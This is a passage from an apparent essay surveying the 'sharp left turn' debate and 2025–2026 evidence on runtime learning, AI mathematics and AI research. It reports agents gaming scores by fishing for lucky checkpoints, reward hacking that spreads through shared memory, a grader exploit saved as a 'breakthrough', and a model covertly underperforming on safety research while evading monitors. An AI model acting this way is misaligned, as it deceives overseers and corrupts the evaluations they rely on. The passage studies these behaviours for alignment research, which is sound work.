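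He adds that uncertainty is easier to handle when judging outcomes than when acting. An AI that isn't sure whether an outcome is good can assume it is bad and avoid it. This caution means missing some opportunities but is usually safe, whereas an AI that doesn't know how to achieve something has to explore.

Byrnes points out that people can have preferences about things they don't know how to do. He has no idea how to make a super-plague, for example, but he is against making one. An AI could learn the same preference from people long before it or they knew how to make one.

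All this is good evidence that AIs will understand human values, but whether they will act on those values is a separate question. Soares had already said that a model's skill at answering moral questions was little evidence that it would. He points out that chimpanzees follow human cues more easily than squirrels do, but this doesn't make an enhanced chimpanzee more likely to give up its hunger and eat purely for the sake of its genes once it understands genetic fitness.

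Millidge concedes that he doesn't fully understand how to instil values in an agent that learns partly by trial and error, without planning from a model of the world. He also warns that an AI trained hard against a weaker reward model may find bad outcomes that the reward model scores highly. Both problems would grow if the AI kept improving while the reward model stayed the same.

### Could research unsettle an AI's aims?

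Millidge's case would be weaker if the thinking needed for difficult work tended to change an AI's goals. Soares raised this possibility in late 2022 while commenting on drafts of Holden Karnofsky's series about AI risk. The two debated it on Slack, and Karnofsky (2023) published a summary that both found reasonably fair, *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*. Soares holds that training an AI to do important scientific research, including alignment research, would be dangerous for deep reasons. In Byrnes's account of his reasoning, such research requires an AI to think about its own thinking, which leads it to reconsider what it is and what it wants.

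In the comments on Karnofsky's summary, one reader describes how that could happen. Researchers who get stuck often ask why they wanted a particular result and whether something else would serve. Suppose an AI working on corrigibility discovers that the original problem has no solution. If it asks the same question about its own assignment, it will start looking for loopholes. If its real goal is only a rough copy of the intended one, the loopholes are likely to lie where the two differ.

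The same reader gives the argument much less weight than Soares does because they disagree about how research works. As this reader describes it, Soares thinks progress depends mainly on noticing that an idea is wrong and dropping it. The reader thinks the slow part is finding useful ideas among an enormous number of possibilities, and that replacing the wrong ones is fairly quick. If the reader is right, an AI could do much valuable research with only occasional reflection of the risky kind. Karnofsky also had counterarguments. Byrnes remains undecided and would want to know how developers had built and trained the AI before saying whether its motives would survive.

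### Byrnes's story of Ev

Byrnes replaces the evolution analogy with a story about a designer. A demigod named Ev builds humans 100,000 years ago and wants each of them to be good at passing on genes. She gives them brains that learn during their lives and drives such as a dislike of pain and a taste for sugar. She tests them in the Africa of that time, makes some adjustments, and leaves. Ev represents the programmers, human learning represents an AI's training, and Ev's absence represents a period in which AIs work things out without detailed human approval.

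When Ev returns in 2025, people take Ozempic because they dislike the hunger she gave them, and they explore video games instead of the countryside. She never managed to make them want genetic fitness itself. If she had, men would bid their life savings for the chance to be sperm donors. This hardly mattered in her test environment, where the drives she gave them produced roughly the right behaviour, but it mattered far more once humans had invented new things to do.

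Byrnes calls this a self-generated distribution shift, meaning that the learners themselves changed the conditions in which they acted. Human abilities carried over because the scientific method works as well on biotechnology as it did on 17th-century physics. Human drives had no comparable test to keep them in line with what Ev intended. The story avoids Pope's objection, since Ev's design stays the same throughout and the argument doesn't rely on an analogy between evolution and gradient descent.

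It also supports a weaker conclusion than Soares's. Byrnes claims only that Ev would be surprised by how modern humans turned out, and that AI developers might be surprised too. Whether Ev should be pleased with modern humans has no answer, because she is fictional and readers can decide exactly what she wants. For example, if people replaced their DNA with some other molecule, she might not mind, or she might be horrified.

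Ev's biggest disadvantage is that she was away for 100,000 years. Developers can watch their AIs much more closely, and Byrnes thinks much of the disagreement is about whether they will. Optimists tend to picture people taking part in nearly every step, as they did with the language models of early 2025. When a person and an AI discover a new option together, the person can say whether they like it, so Millidge's argument works well. Pessimists picture an AI that produces ideas, selects the good ones and builds on them by itself, until it reaches options that no person has judged.

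*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* says that people can still understand what current models are doing by reviewing their work directly. Byrnes doubts that this will last. To run a company, for instance, an AI would have to keep figuring out things that nobody had predicted, so developers will want AIs that do this. He favours testing them before release but does not expect the tests to give much confidence. He says he has seen a great deal of human behaviour and is still radically uncertain about what humanity will do in future.

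Developers might instead succeed where Ev failed by giving an AI the right goal explicitly. One commenter on Byrnes's review points out that they already provide far more detail than she did, including case law, philosophy and written rules of conduct. Another argues that goals expressed as concepts carry over to new situations better than drives tied to the senses, such as a taste for sugar. Byrnes thinks such plans have some chance, but he leans pessimistic because the goal would have to survive repeated upheavals in the AI's ideas, and there is no precedent to show how that might go.

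He mentions that developers could get around the problem by giving AIs social and moral drives resembling the better human ones and accepting whatever the AIs came to want after learning and reflection. People already treat each new generation of humans much the same way, although they can't predict what it will choose.

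## What do the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 show?

In the footnotes to his 2022 essay, Soares imagines a critic asking whether he will keep believing that alignment is hard even as evidence arrives that it is easy. He replies that he doesn't plan to ignore evidence. He is naming in advance some things that would not count as evidence that alignment is easy, partly so that he can refer back to the essay when somebody asks him to change his mind. His main example is a language model that answers moral questions as well as it answers any others.

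Soares also said that a technical understanding of intelligence might undermine his model. AIs that passed certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn might also undermine it, though he could not define these thresholds and only hoped to recognize them. A full superintelligence that never took the turn would convince him he was wrong, but too late to affect what he worked on.

This answers part of the charge, because a prediction about dangerous AIs can be right even if weak ones behave well, and Soares said so before most of that good behaviour appeared. But nobody else can test for a threshold that only he would recognize. He also expected AIs to score better and better on measures of alignment before the turn, so his supporters can't cite misbehaviour by current models as something he predicted.

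Researchers can still test parts of the mechanism by measuring whether an AI with fixed weights becomes much more capable while it runs and, if it does, whether it still behaves as well as before.

### How much ability do AIs gain while running?

One way to find out is to keep the model the same and change only what it can remember. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two ways of running one model on them. In the standard version, Astra carried forward only the notes it chose to write. In the other, it also kept its private reasoning from one request to the next, and the software condensed long conversations so that earlier work stayed available. The scores were:

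| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Private reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. Astra did better on the lowest reasoning setting with its private reasoning kept than on the highest with only notes. Extra reasoning helped a good deal when memory was poor, although the low setting did worse than no reasoning. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. After a change in memory handling, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced only a sixth as much text.

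These results resemble an overhang, in which a model has capabilities it can't fully use without a better memory. A safety tester who saw only the 62.7% result could badly underestimate what the same model could do with one.

Astra had to learn something in each game, and it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels. When ARC Prize let it write and run code, it built a maze solver for one game, added rules for combat, then modelled the moving patrols and checked its predictions against what happened. But its notes lasted for only one game, and the games have fixed rules and definite goals, so the experiment is good evidence of runtime learning only in small, closed environments.

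Epoch AI, a research group, tested whether models improve with practice by having them repeatedly play *Earthborne Rangers*, an obscure card-based board game whose introductory segment takes an experienced human two to four hours. The models could take notes, and Epoch scored them on how many of 21 objectives they reached in their final games. Epoch's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported in July that scores stayed flat over as many as 30 playthroughs. The newer models outscored those of a year before only because they started out better. They kept choosing the same few decks and making the same tactical mistakes.

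Epoch now gives a model eight practice games followed by two scored ones, and compares its best score with what it achieves in two games without practice. In July the difference was about zero or negative. By October, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with practice in one version of the test, and other leading models completed two or three more. Epoch also reported that GPT-6 Astra had reached a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting a single powerful card. Epoch banned the card, although Epoch's best human player had used the same trick.

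Going from nothing to five objectives in a few months is fast, but there was little sign that the gains would compound. Epoch tried 18 playthroughs instead of 10 and stopped because the extra ones had little effect. In July, an outside auditor found that the agents filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in them. One would expect this weakness from an AI that can generate ideas but cannot select among them, and Byrnes considers such selection essential to open-ended progress. Epoch has since seen more capable models take better notes.

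A more elaborate agent program doesn't necessarily help. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* scores systems on sequences of tasks in which earlier experience is useful. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.196 when it learned from examples in its context and 0.185 inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the average gain was the same in both setups.

All three tests show that runtime learning can now matter a great deal. None of them comes close to showing the imbalance between learning in use and learning in training that Pope thinks a humanlike jump would require. The models acquired most of their skill at reasoning and note-taking in training, before they saw the games.

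### Do mathematical proofs show open-ended learning?

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes wrote in January 2025 that AI had not yet autonomously proved any long-standing mathematical conjecture, though he joked that he hadn't checked the news for several hours. This remained true until May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about the unit distance problem, a well-known question in geometry. It was a general-purpose model that OpenAI had not trained specifically for mathematics.

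Larger results followed in October, when OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI announced the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, along with results in computer science and physics.

Byrnes's argument did not depend on the remark. He had pointed out that programs such as Lean can check formal proofs with complete reliability, but that nothing comparable exists for law, military strategy or running a business. An AI could therefore prove famous conjectures and still be bad at judging ideas in those fields.

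OpenAI's release of results on 372 open problems in October 2026 gives some evidence on this point. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model. OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 as fully solved and had complete Lean proofs for 42%. For the rest, the model or OpenAI's staff must have judged the arguments some other way. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, a good record for work at this level. This suggests that the model could often recognize a sound argument without a complete machine check. But OpenAI published its prompts for only ten results, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the judging the model did.

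Some of the results also build on others. The release includes an answer to Hilbert's tenth problem for the rational numbers, a famous question about equations. The proof relies on two other new results from the release. Four papers cite a new theorem about the Riemann zeta function. This looks like the accumulation of ideas that Byrnes described, though it happened across a set of papers and the model's weights need not have changed.

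The AI had little time to learn while working on most of the individual proofs. Leech and colleagues put the average at about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation, and Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that almost all came from one agent and one prompt. A month earlier, OpenAI had used about 10,000 agents and millions of dollars of computation on a single problem about the motion of fluids, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The October results are therefore better evidence of how far trained ability can reach than of learning at runtime. They support Soares's expectation that AIs would perform remarkable feats without specific training for them, but they are weaker evidence that an AI can keep extending its own knowledge.

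AI research has been harder for these systems. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether two models could each invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The human method, which neither model had seen, teaches a model from its own earlier mistakes. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after Owen and Bye accounted for how much it slowed training. Claude Fable 5 found no real improvement.

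Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a higher score. Their records show that they did this knowingly. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Two newer models probably had the human method in their training data, but neither fully matched it. GPT-6 Astra came closest, by partly rebuilding the method without saying so.

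Other tests of AI research had similar results. Prime Intellect also kept its agents off the internet, and none of them produced a fundamentally new method. In CRUX, a Princeton evaluation project described by MINT Research, agents wrote papers, which human researchers graded and rejected.

Mathematics and AI research both have scores, so having a score cannot be the only difference. A proof is right or wrong and takes little effort to check, whereas a training run is slow and expensive, and chance can make a useless method look good. An agent doing AI research needs to judge which results are real, and finding that out has to be one of its goals. Sol and Fable 5 had thousands of hours of experiments to learn from and used some of them to game the scoring. Their failure is evidence about runtime learning, but one research problem is too few to show how general the failure is.

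### Does alignment hold when agents learn at runtime?

The agents in Owen and Bye's test misbehaved, but not necessarily because of anything they learned during it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) separates misbehavior from learning more carefully. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents from six leading models, whose weights stayed fixed throughout.

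The agents worked on programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed that test. Their instructions forbade them to tamper with the tests or write special code for particular inputs. An honest agent could submit code that failed the test, or stop and report the fault. Most of the experiments used gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone.

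Vaid then gave teams of agents a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. This was mostly due to a sentence in the instructions saying that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Without that sentence, only 4 of 68 cheated. After seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

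Catching a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents saw a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance. An honest agent's warning in the team chat worked much better if it came before the system accepted the cheat.

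Vaid also built networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Nobody labelled any code as accepted. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

These agents changed their behavior because of what they read while running, so the study is relevant to runtime learning. It does not show that they acquired new goals. They may have inferred from an accepted cheat that cheating was allowed, or they may have found in it code that worked when every honest attempt had failed. Vaid finds support for both explanations.

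The effect also faded. On a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem. Soares's argument depends on changes that last and build on one another, and Vaid leaves open whether a cheat that entered a shared memory or a training set would cause such changes.

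Not every model copied the cheats. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Better alignment training may explain this, but Vaid mentions that another team found the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. The ranking of models may depend heavily on the task.

An incident at Google DeepMind comes closer to what Soares had in mind, because an agent found the cheat on its own and kept it. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents working on mathematical proofs. One agent discovered a weakness in the program that graded the proofs and saved it in its memory as a breakthrough for future runs. The system added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the false proofs. The group soon "solved" all 34 of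 its remaining problems. The memory and shared library, which should make a group of agents more capable, also spread the cheat.

It's harder to say how much such spread changes agents that were well behaved to begin with. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents that learned ways of cheating from a message board. They probably found the board only because they were already looking for a way to cheat, so what they read there may have encouraged a fault that training had left in them.

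### How far does alignment training carry over?

A fault learned in training can spread beyond the task that produced it. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues (2025) tested models at successive stages of reinforcement learning. When the models began to cheat on their training tasks, they also became more deceptive and more willing to take harmful actions in unrelated tests. This misalignment generalized during the developer's own training, without runtime learning.

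Good conduct can also carry over to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained an older Anthropic model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, and its own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did stories of AIs behaving well. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. That last result resembles the local patches that Yudkowsky warned about, while the others show that developers can do better than patching. However, people had still written the new situations for the model, and it had not become much more capable between training and testing.

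Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team was less hopeful. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), he wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This judgement about training in general is compatible with Kutasov's successes if methods like theirs are the exception.

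OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in a set of coding tasks presented as safety research, and about 16% in matching tasks presented as capabilities research. The gap grew during training, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had almost none. Astra did not tell users that it was doing worse, and OpenAI's monitors mostly failed to detect the underperformance.

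The gap widened during reinforcement learning, while OpenAI was still adjusting the weights, so the study is evidence about training, even though a more capable model with a new and hidden fault may resemble an early sign of what Soares predicted. The drop also went along with ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved teaching models to evade monitoring. OpenAI concedes that an open refusal would arguably have been right in many of these cases. Astra may have learned some of the scruples its developers wanted without learning to be open about them.
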